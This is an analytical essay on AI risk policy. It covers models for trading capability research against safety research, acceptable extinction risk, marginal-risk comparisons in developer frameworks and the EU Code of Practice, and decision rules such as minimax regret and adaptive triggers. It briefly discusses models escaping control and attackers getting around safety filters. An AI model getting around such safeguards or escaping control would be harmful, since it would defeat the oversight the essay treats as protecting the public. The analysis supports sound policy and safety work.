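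A company that already spends heavily on capability research loses little time by giving up one point of it, so research is the natural place to cut. When safety researchers learn mostly by studying models already in use, extra chips help them less than extra time does. A larger budget raises the threshold because customers value each unit more when they have fewer left. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly extra services lose value to customers. It rises to 240 percent with a fourth root in place of the square root, and Gan says this curve is a choice rather than an estimate.

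If the other assumptions are unchanged, extra safety research should take some computing power from capability research whenever capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 percent of its spending on computing power in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, as did at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 figure that extra safety research should come from slowing capability work. This is reasonable but uncertain, because the 73 percent includes serving free users and other internal uses. As Gan acknowledges, capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

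The dispute hardly matters for small sacrifices. With the 11.5 percent budget, letting the company also cut capability research lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 percentage points. With a budget six times as large, this change lowers the risk from 30 percent to 21 percent if customers can use the freed chips, and to 14.5 percent if they can't.

Gan also shows that a badly specified baseline can accidentally produce an impressive result. In one version, customers go back to 45 percent of the computing power after the endpoint even though they could use more. The best two-stage schedule then seems to lower the risk to 38.6 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the best schedule that takes computing power from customers. The two-stage schedule delays the endpoint by 9.6 months and gives customers 93 percent of the computing power in the meantime. Because the baseline company finishes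 on time and then serves its customers less, the delay looks like a benefit to customers, which allows more safety research early on. The gain disappears once both companies make sensible use of their chips after the endpoint.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

Gan's threshold holds even if the estimate of the risk is wrong, because it compares two ways of reducing the same hazard, and the level of that hazard cancels out. The level does matter for the decision whether to accept the risk at all, because the risk is then weighed against income or years of life.

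Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a deliberately simple model in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. For the average American, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Running AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. This is less than the 10 percent gain from growth, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

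If running AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should keep running it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, AI should run for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, AI should run for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

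Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. An error of one percentage point in the annual risk changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none, whereas the same kind of error would not change Gan's threshold. Jones's model also has no safety research, so society can only run AI or stop it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk, a possibility that Gan's model adds.

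Longer lives could justify far more risk than higher incomes could. In a second version of Jones's model, the danger comes only once, when people adopt AI. If each doubling of income adds half as much to well-being as the last, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Even unlimited wealth would raise this only to 7.1 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because another century of life is worth a great deal even to people so rich that more money hardly helps them.

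The calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Gan takes the budget of 11.5 percent as given, so the model doesn't show whether that is the right amount to spend. Jones (2025) addresses that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting from the value that American agencies put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The main case assumes that the risk over the next decade is 1 percent and that spending can eliminate at most half of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. With a risk of 0.5 percent, it is 8.3 percent. Neither figure counts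 the welfare of future generations.

Halving the assumed risk roughly halves the spending that Jones can justify, so the size of the budget depends on a risk that nobody knows. The case for spending something is more robust, since spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with safety spending that achieves little.

The same valuation can be used to estimate roughly what Gan's schedule could be worth to people who think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were 1 percent and a loss of control killed everyone, the schedule would reduce the risk by about half a percentage point, which would be worth about $48,000 per American. Comparing this benefit with the cost would still require putting a price on the lost services.

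### When standing still is unsafe

In Jones's model of when to stop AI, stopping ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question this for technology as a whole. If dangerous technologies already exist, a world that stops technological progress remains exposed to them. Suppose they carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year and it would take 100 years of progress to make them safe. The total risk is then 9.5 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the exposure would last 50 years and the total risk would be 4.9 percent. If progress stopped for good, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

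The second part of their argument is about wealth. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption means less to them and survival means more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The danger could therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period closer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that health has taken up a growing share of research and development, which is some evidence that richer societies care more about staying alive. But it is weak evidence that they will pay to prevent extinction, because people can buy better health for themselves, while protection from extinction benefits everybody whether or not they paid for it.

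According to *Summary*, a digest of the paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects three arguments that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will give way to a safer period, including one based on rising wealth. If the danger never falls, faster progress doesn't shorten humanity's exposure to it.

Speed can also be dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk from advancing technology "transition risk", which corresponds to Gan's "step risk". Doing the same experiments in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged if each experiment is as safe as before. But if working twice as fast triples the yearly risk, the total rises by half. In a passage quoted by *Strategy* (2026), they accept that this can limit the safest rate of growth, but argue that the rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. In a 2024 version of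 their paper, they allow that acceleration can raise the total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if governments respond badly enough. A race between AI companies with little regulation could meet both conditions.

The argument is strongest against halting technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. A limit on AI capability research alone would let vaccine and AI safety research continue, but it would still lose some safety benefits if more capable AI would have helped with either.

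Gan borrows the distinction between the two kinds of risk and adds safety knowledge to work out when slowing capability research would raise the total hazard. In the main case, slower research lowers the hazard, because the benefit of the extra learning is more than five times the harm of the longer exposure. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the harm is larger than the benefit. The benefit and harm are equal at about 16 percent of the assumed productivity. At that level, safety researchers with 5 percent of the computing power would need about four years to halve the danger, rather than the eight months in the main case.

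## Judging a release against a reference model

Gan's model covers a company's path through a whole takeoff. A developer with one finished model only needs to know how much risk releasing it would add to what would exist otherwise. This marginal risk depends on what people would use instead.

### Four possible references

Suppose that 100 amateurs attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with the help of a new model, and 12 succeed. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

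| What the amateurs would otherwise use | Successes without the new model | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 3 | 9 |
| Today's web search | 5 | 7 |
| The developer's previous model | 10 | 2 |
| A rival's model, already available | 12 | 0 |

The first line shows how AI as a whole has changed the danger, and the third shows how the upgrade changes it. The last line matters to someone deciding whether withholding the model would stop anyone.

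Web search no longer works as a reference without AI, because search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text, so a developer who wants such a reference has to pick a date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date for new kinds of weapons. Its test is whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

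Fixing the reference at 2021 keeps it from rising each time somebody releases a better model. But once every leading model is far above the 2021 level, a developer can't use the comparison to work out what one more release would change. OpenAI instead uses the comparison to decide when a model needs strong safeguards before release.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. If the new model's filters reliably block requests for help with the procedure, the model may add nothing over web search, however capable it is. If someone finds a way around the filters a week later, the added risk rises sharply. A developer therefore needs two estimates, one for the model as customers will get it and one for the model with its safeguards removed.

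### An experiment with a control group

Researchers can measure uplift in dangerous skills the same way they measure it in programming, by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material. The control group could use the internet but no language models, while the other group could use both.

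Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the control group. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, though even this gap could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible both with AI slightly hindering people and with AI more than doubling their chances.

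The reference in this experiment was the internet without language models. If the control group had used 2024 models, the experiment would have measured only a year's improvement, and the estimate would probably have been smaller. The result also gives no reassurance about a model released in late 2026, because the models in the experiment are well over a year old. Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit. METR had this problem when programmers refused to work without AI. People who use AI every day may also do worse without it than people did in 2021.

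### The European Union's comparison rule

Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, but the Act itself is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

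The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer do less work on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

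The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The developer may ignore negligible differences, and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

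The developer has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and compare the models separately for each risk. A new model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but still need a full risk assessment for cyberattacks.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the rule with a family of models. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it can use that result for the smaller two, provided they have similar safeguards. For a model that qualifies, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another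 or complete the work it skipped.

A company will rarely be able to use a rival's model as the reference. Samwald and colleagues presume that a company knows its own models well enough, but they presume this for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). OpenAI does not have Claude's parameters, so it can hardly use Claude to avoid testing a GPT model. An open-weight model meets the parameter condition, so it might qualify if its developer also shared enough other information.

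Rival models matter more in the Code's security rules, which do not require a developer to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, since a thief could download a more capable model for free. The exemption does not cover a model that only equals the best open-weight one.

### Developers' clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that adjusting its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.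 Fortune (2025) reported that the clause could apply even to a model with "critical" risk, whereas OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium".

The clause may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Such safeguards are expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which gives some idea of what a company could save by matching a less careful rival.

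Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, having previously promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

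The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, allows the company to argue that its models add relatively little to the risks others unavoidably create. If Anthropic relies on this argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

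Anthropic makes firmer promises for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when an equally advanced rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not committed to it.

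Meta builds the comparison into its definition of risk. Under version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates to July 2025, a model reaches the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this needs no separate clause about rivals, because a model is no longer unique once another can do the same. OpenAI, which based its criteria partly on Meta's, tracks a danger only if people could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools, but its example of existing tools is those available in 2021.

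In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned more generally that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

### Ten small steps

If developers judge each release against the last, many small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody ever decided to accept. Suppose that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2 percent a year, and that each of ten releases adds one percentage point:

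| Release | Annual risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

A developer that accepts an increase in annual risk of up to 2 percentage points per release will approve all ten releases, and the annual risk will be six times as high as at the start. If the developer applied the same limit to the total increase since the start, it would reject the third release. Measuring each increase relative to the previous release is even more misleading. The first release raises the risk by half and the tenth by only an eleventh, so each looks less harmful than the one before.

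If the releases come a year apart, the chance of at least one attack over the ten years is 54 percent, compared with 18 percent if the risk had stayed at 2 percent.

Small steps are also hard to detect. If these percentages were success rates in an uplift experiment, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent. For a rise from 2 to 12 percent, about 100 per group would be enough. A developer that tests each model only against its predecessor could therefore run ten experiments in good faith, find no significant difference in any of them, and miss a sixfold increase from 2 to 12 percent.

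The current rules are exposed to this problem to different degrees, depending on when the reference moves. OpenAI's 2021 reference is fixed. Anthropic has to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Releasing a model without an analysis does not reset the comparison, so several small upgrades will eventually add up to trigger this rule. However, Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

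The Code is less clear about whether a model judged similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next. If it could, the danger would gradually increase, because the Code lets developers disregard small gains in capability. But a new reference has to complete the full assessment, and Samwald and colleagues describe models that benefited from the similarly safe rule as having skipped parts of that assessment. On that reading, such a model can't become a reference, and the developer has to keep comparing new models with the original. It would be better if the Code stated this outright.

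A fixed starting point can also mislead. If rivals would have raised the annual risk from 2 to 9 percent even without this developer's ten releases, those releases together added 3 percentage points rather than 10. To measure its own contribution, the developer has to compare the whole series of releases with a world in which it made none of them, instead of comparing each release with the previous one.

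### When an equal model is already available

Developers can argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally good one. The harm prevented depends on how many attackers would switch. If misuse of the new model would add 10 percentage points to the annual risk, but attackers using a rival's model would add 9 points anyway, withholding the new model prevents only 1 point and deprives every legitimate customer of it.

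The reply is strongest for misuse, when the alternative is an open-weight model that is just as useful for the particular harm, because nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it. The reply is weaker when the rival offers its model only through its own servers, since the rival can tighten its filters or ban suspicious users. High scores on general benchmarks aren't enough to show that two models are equally dangerous, because one may know much more virology or be easier to trick.

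The leading developer can't use the reply until a rival catches up. If the leader's release would add 6 points to the annual risk and the rival is two months behind, waiting those two months prevents about 1 point of risk. Software companies could also use the time to fix flaws that the new model has found, which would lower the risk from the rival's model too.

The reply mostly fails for accidents and loss of control. A second company's model adds to the danger from the first, because each can go wrong on its own. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. An equally capable model at another company would not have prevented that incident.

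The reply also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed. Suppose two developers take turns making the ten releases in the table. Each can correctly point out every time that the other's latest model is already almost as dangerous, but together they raise the risk from 2 to 12 percent. If one of them had stopped, the other might have slowed down too. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the rival, which limits this problem for safeguards. Two companies that both kept such a promise could not drive each other to weaken their safeguards, but a third with hardly any safeguards could still lead both to reduce theirs almost to its level.

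The cumulative objection holds for risks that add up across models and for developers whose releases set the pace for others, while the reply holds for a developer that follows others to market with a model no more dangerous than a freely available one. Most release decisions at the leading companies are closer to the first case, since their newest models are more capable than anything people can download.

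A regulator can rely on the reply less than a company can. Anthropic may treat OpenAI's releases as circumstances outside its control, but the European Commission can restrict both companies' models in the EU, so it can't excuse each company's release by pointing to the other's. It can do much less about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so even a regulator has to accept the reply for those.

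## Choosing a pathway when no baseline holds

A baseline that lasts only a few months is of little use, and new evidence, measurements and policies have been overturning AI baselines about that quickly. Governments and companies still have to choose a pathway. Planners of flood defences and power grids have methods for choosing without an agreed baseline, and some of these methods require very few assumptions.

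Suppose a government has to decide how a developer may release a powerful new model. Under immediate release, everyone can use it at once. Under staged release, vetted organisations get it first and the public later. Under hold, it stays inside the company. The invented figures below show how much better or worse off the country ends up than today, in points, depending on how fast AI progresses:

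| Pathway | Slow | Trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10 | 8 | −40 |
| Staged release | 7 | 7 | −10 |
| Hold | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Fast progress does damage here because attackers learn to misuse new models before anyone can repair the weaknesses they exploit.

### Comparing the pathways with each other

The analyst can compare two pathways without a baseline by subtracting one row from the other. Staged release does 3 points worse than immediate release if progress is slow, 1 point worse if it is on trend, and 30 points better if it is fast. Compared with holding, staged release does 7 points better if progress is slow, 6 points better if it is on trend, and 6 points worse if it is fast.

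Sometimes this is enough to reject an option. A clumsy version of staged release that scored 6, 6 and −12 would be worse than the one in the table at any pace of progress, so the government could reject it without forecasting that pace.

When each pathway is better in some respect, the analyst can work out how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to reverse the result. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, compares AI that assists people with AI that acts autonomously, a future it calls Agent World. On average, forgoing Agent World through 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits missing from the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. The range reflects different attitudes to risk.

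Whether such a large loss is justified depends on the missing benefits. At the value American agencies put on a life, avoiding a 1 to 3 percent risk that autonomous AI kills everyone would offset it. The loss would be hard to justify if the only benefit were slightly less disruption in the labour market.

### Repeating the comparison under several baselines

Officials will usually still want to know what a pathway achieves compared with some reference. If nobody can agree on one, the analyst can use several and report which results survive. One team might compare staged release with today's conditions, and another with what the developer would do if the government decided nothing. Say that the developer's own plan would yield 8, 7 and −25 points:

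| Effect of staged release | Slow | Trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with today's conditions | 7 | 7 | −10 |
| Compared with the developer's own plan | −1 | 0 | 15 |

If progress is fast, one team will report that staged release loses 10 points and the other that it gains 15. But both will find that staged release beats immediate release by 30 points, because each team subtracts a single baseline score from every pathway in a column. Changing the baseline can therefore change whether staged release appears to help or harm the country, but not the order of the pathways within a column.

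The order still differs between columns. Immediate release is best in two of the three and disastrous in the other, so the government needs a way to weigh the columns against each other.

### Regret

Regret is the difference between a pathway's outcome in a given state of the world and the outcome of the best available pathway in that state. If progress is fast, the government's best option is to hold, which loses 4 points. Immediate release loses 40, so its regret is 36.

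| Regret | Slow | Trend | Fast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Staged release | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Hold | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the government picks the pathway with the smallest maximum regret. Here that pathway is staged release, which is never more than 6 points behind the best choice.

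Maximin, a simpler rule, compares pathways only by their worst payoffs. It would favor holding, since losing 4 points is better than losing 10 or 40. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer regret. Suppose a disaster is also possible, in which the government would lose 99 points if it holds and 100 if it does anything else. Under maximin, this one-point difference would determine the decision. Measured as regret, the difference is still only one point, so the other columns matter more.

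Anderson and Zachary also tried both rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the worst-case rule, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. Minimax regret's improvement over the worst-case rule is small. A stronger reason for public bodies to use it is that it gives them a fixed procedure without disputed probabilities, which helps them answer accusations of favouritism.

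Savage also objected that someone who follows the worst-case rule may choose to ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) recounts in *Minimax and the value of information*. Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. That would be a serious drawback for decisions about AI, where useful evidence arrives every month.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

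Now an adviser proposes a fourth option, an emergency restriction on AI models that people already use. The restriction would leave the country 20 points worse off if progress is slow or on trend, and 10 points better off if progress is fast.

| Pathway | Slow | Trend | Fast | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10 | 8 | −40 | 36 | 50 |
| Staged release | 7 | 7 | −10 | 6 | 20 |
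| Hold | 0 | 1 | −4 | 10 | 14 |
| Emergency restriction | −20 | −20 | 10 | – | 30 |

The hold pathway now has the smallest maximum regret, although nothing about it has changed. The restriction ranks third, but it raises the best possible result under fast progress from −4 to 10, which adds 14 points to every other pathway's regret in that scenario. Staged release still has the smaller maximum regret when the analyst compares it with any one of the other three pathways, and it loses only when hold and the restriction are both on the list.

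Most people expect that adding an option will not change the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary warn that people can game minimax regret because it violates this principle. An official who wants the government to hold could propose a drastic restriction, with no intention of adopting it, to make the rule favor holding.

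The economist Charles Manski defends the rule against an objection that goes back to Herman Chernoff, who wrote in 1954 that he felt a reasonable rule should not work this way. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) points out that Chernoff gave no argument beyond this feeling, and denies that obeying the principle behind the objection is a virtue in itself. People who follow the rule can generally still find a choice that no other option dominates.

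Defenders of the rule can also accept a weaker principle, that an option which would never be the single best choice in any state cannot change the decision. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this principle in its mathematical treatment of the rule. If the restriction scored −5 under fast progress, for example, staged release would still be chosen. At 10 points, the restriction would be the best choice in that state, so learning about it shows that a prepared government could gain from fast progress and that being unprepared is worse than anyone had thought.

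This defence works if the government could adopt the restriction and the 10 points are credible. Otherwise, the restriction does not belong on the list. The government can guard against gaming by fixing the list before anyone calculates the regrets, and by publishing the result with and without any disputed option. It should also ask whether it has to choose between the restriction and staged release now, since it may be able to start with staged release and impose the restriction later.

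### Searching for the conditions of failure

In a table with three columns, a single label such as "fast progress" could mean many different things. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, replaces the columns with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. The method grew out of arguments about military simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the war with their combat models. The modellers declined, saying they used the models for insight rather than prediction, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight.

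Lempert's answer was to use a model to find out when a plan fails. The analyst runs each plan through all the futures and searches the results for conditions the failures share, which become the scenarios. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those conditions and runs it again. People who disagree about the future can take part, because they only have to agree on a plan.

In an early application to climate policy, researchers compared a carbon tax with a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs and produced 1,611 futures. All of these matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did better only if new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage, and even then not by much. A computer search for futures that would contradict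 this conclusion found none.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied the method to AI, testing 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. In the model, horizontal automation means that machines take over work people do now, and vertical automation means that processes machines already run are improved. All the best packages strongly encourage vertical automation, whether the aim is growth or less inequality. Whether to encourage horizontal automation too depends mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

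A finance ministry could therefore act on the first result now and measure those two conditions before deciding on the rest. It would have some trouble with the first, however. Sytsma also calls for better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart within firms, and without them a tax break for one could easily pay for the other.

Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies against disruptions ranging from mild shocks to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a certain level. The two papers' results are compatible, since one tests incentives for firms and the other tests support for households. But each result is robust only relative to the policies that paper compared. The DeepMind paper's ranking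 also depends on the quality of its automated evaluation.

In the invented example, the analyst simulates staged release in 1,000 futures and counts a loss of more than 5 points as a failure. Staged release fails in 120 of them. In 105 of these, AI capabilities double in less than four months and the developer takes more than 30 days to fix a newly discovered weakness. The government may have little control over the speed of progress, but it can require faster repairs. The analyst can then rerun the 1,000 futures with that requirement and count the remaining failures.

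*Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, describes a last step, in which the analyst plots the expected result of every policy against the probability of the conditions that cause trouble. For the original three pathways, with slow progress and trend progress equally likely, the expected results are:

| Probability of fast progress | Immediate release | Staged release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
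| 2% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 20% | −0.8 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 60% | −20.4 | −3.2 | −2.2 |

Staged release has the best expected result when the probability of fast progress is between about 6 and 52 percent. An adviser who estimates 10 percent and one who estimates 45 can therefore recommend the same pathway. The emergency restriction has the best expected result only above about 59 percent, so it does not affect this range.

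### Triggers and switching

Unlike the methods so far, adaptive planning does not treat the decision as final. The government starts with one pathway and agrees in advance to switch to another if a specified observable event, called a trigger, occurs. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues combined two earlier forms of this idea in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) and illustrated the result with a water plan for the Rhine Delta.

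Dutch planners had a problem much like the one with AI baselines. When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, the authorities had to revise every plan based on the old ones. So the planners first worked out the conditions under which each measure would fail, and used scenarios only to estimate when those conditions might arrive. If a flood barrier can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, a new climate scenario may change the date when it becomes inadequate, but not the one-metre limit.

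Similarly, staged release might work only as long as developers can repair a model's weaknesses before the next model arrives. If repairs take 60 days and a new model currently arrives every 120, staged release would fail once the interval drops to 60 days, whenever that happens.

The trigger has to come before the failure, because the government needs time to prepare. If the interval halves every year and a restriction takes six months to prepare, work has to begin when the interval is down to 85 days for the restriction to be ready at 60. But if the interval halves every six months, it will fall from 85 days to 60 in three months, and the restriction will be three months late. The government should therefore watch how fast the interval is shrinking as well as its length.

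Adding a trigger to staged release changes the earlier comparison. Suppose that the preparations cost 1 point in every state and that a timely switch to the emergency restriction turns the loss under fast progress into a gain of 4:

| Staged release with a trigger | Slow | Trend | Fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives in time | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Signal arrives too late | 6 | 6 | −12 | 22 |
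| False alarm on trend | 6 | −8 | 4 | 16 |

With a timely signal, the maximum regret is 6, far below the 14 for holding. A late signal or a false alarm raises the plan's maximum regret above that of holding. The quality of the signal therefore matters more than the choice of starting pathway. Serious attacks make poor triggers because they are rare, so a year without one provides little evidence about the danger. Indicators that change steadily, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, give earlier warning.

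A signal also has to be informative enough to change the decision. Suppose the government puts the chance of fast progress at 20 percent, and a warning sign would appear in 80 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of the others. Seeing the sign raises the probability to 50 percent, which is still within the range where staged release is best. If the sign appears in only 10 percent of the other worlds, the probability rises to 67 percent, and holding becomes the best of the original three pathways.

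### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different kinds of policy in their April 2026 RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Evaluators therefore need access before release. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and starting it is expensive.

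Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, but they have to prepare that help earlier because legislatures and agencies need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining may not be enough if AI displaces many kinds of workers at once, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

The conditional forecasts they call for would also help with the invented example. The government needs to know how likely fast progress is under staged release and under a hold. If immediate release made fast progress more likely, the table would understate the danger of releasing immediately.

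The review recommends clear triggers for reassessing plans but warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

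The same history could support the opposite conclusion, since governments may have done nothing after those milestones because nobody had committed in advance to a response. But an advance commitment may not hold either. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause. A sensible compromise would be a default under which the restriction takes effect 30 days after the trigger unless the minister publishes a reason for stopping it. The government would keep its discretion but could no longer let the trigger pass unnoticed.

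Somebody also has to be able to tell whether the trigger has occurred. One of the review's examples is AI taking over more than half of AI research, which only the AI companies can measure well. They may be reluctant to share the figures, because competitors and regulators would use them. Outsiders' estimates are much rougher. METR's figures for autumn 2026 span such a wide range that nobody could tell from them whether the speed-up from AI had crossed a threshold of 1.7.

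### The unequal costs of error

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, governments will have paid early for evaluators and technical staff who would be useful anyway.

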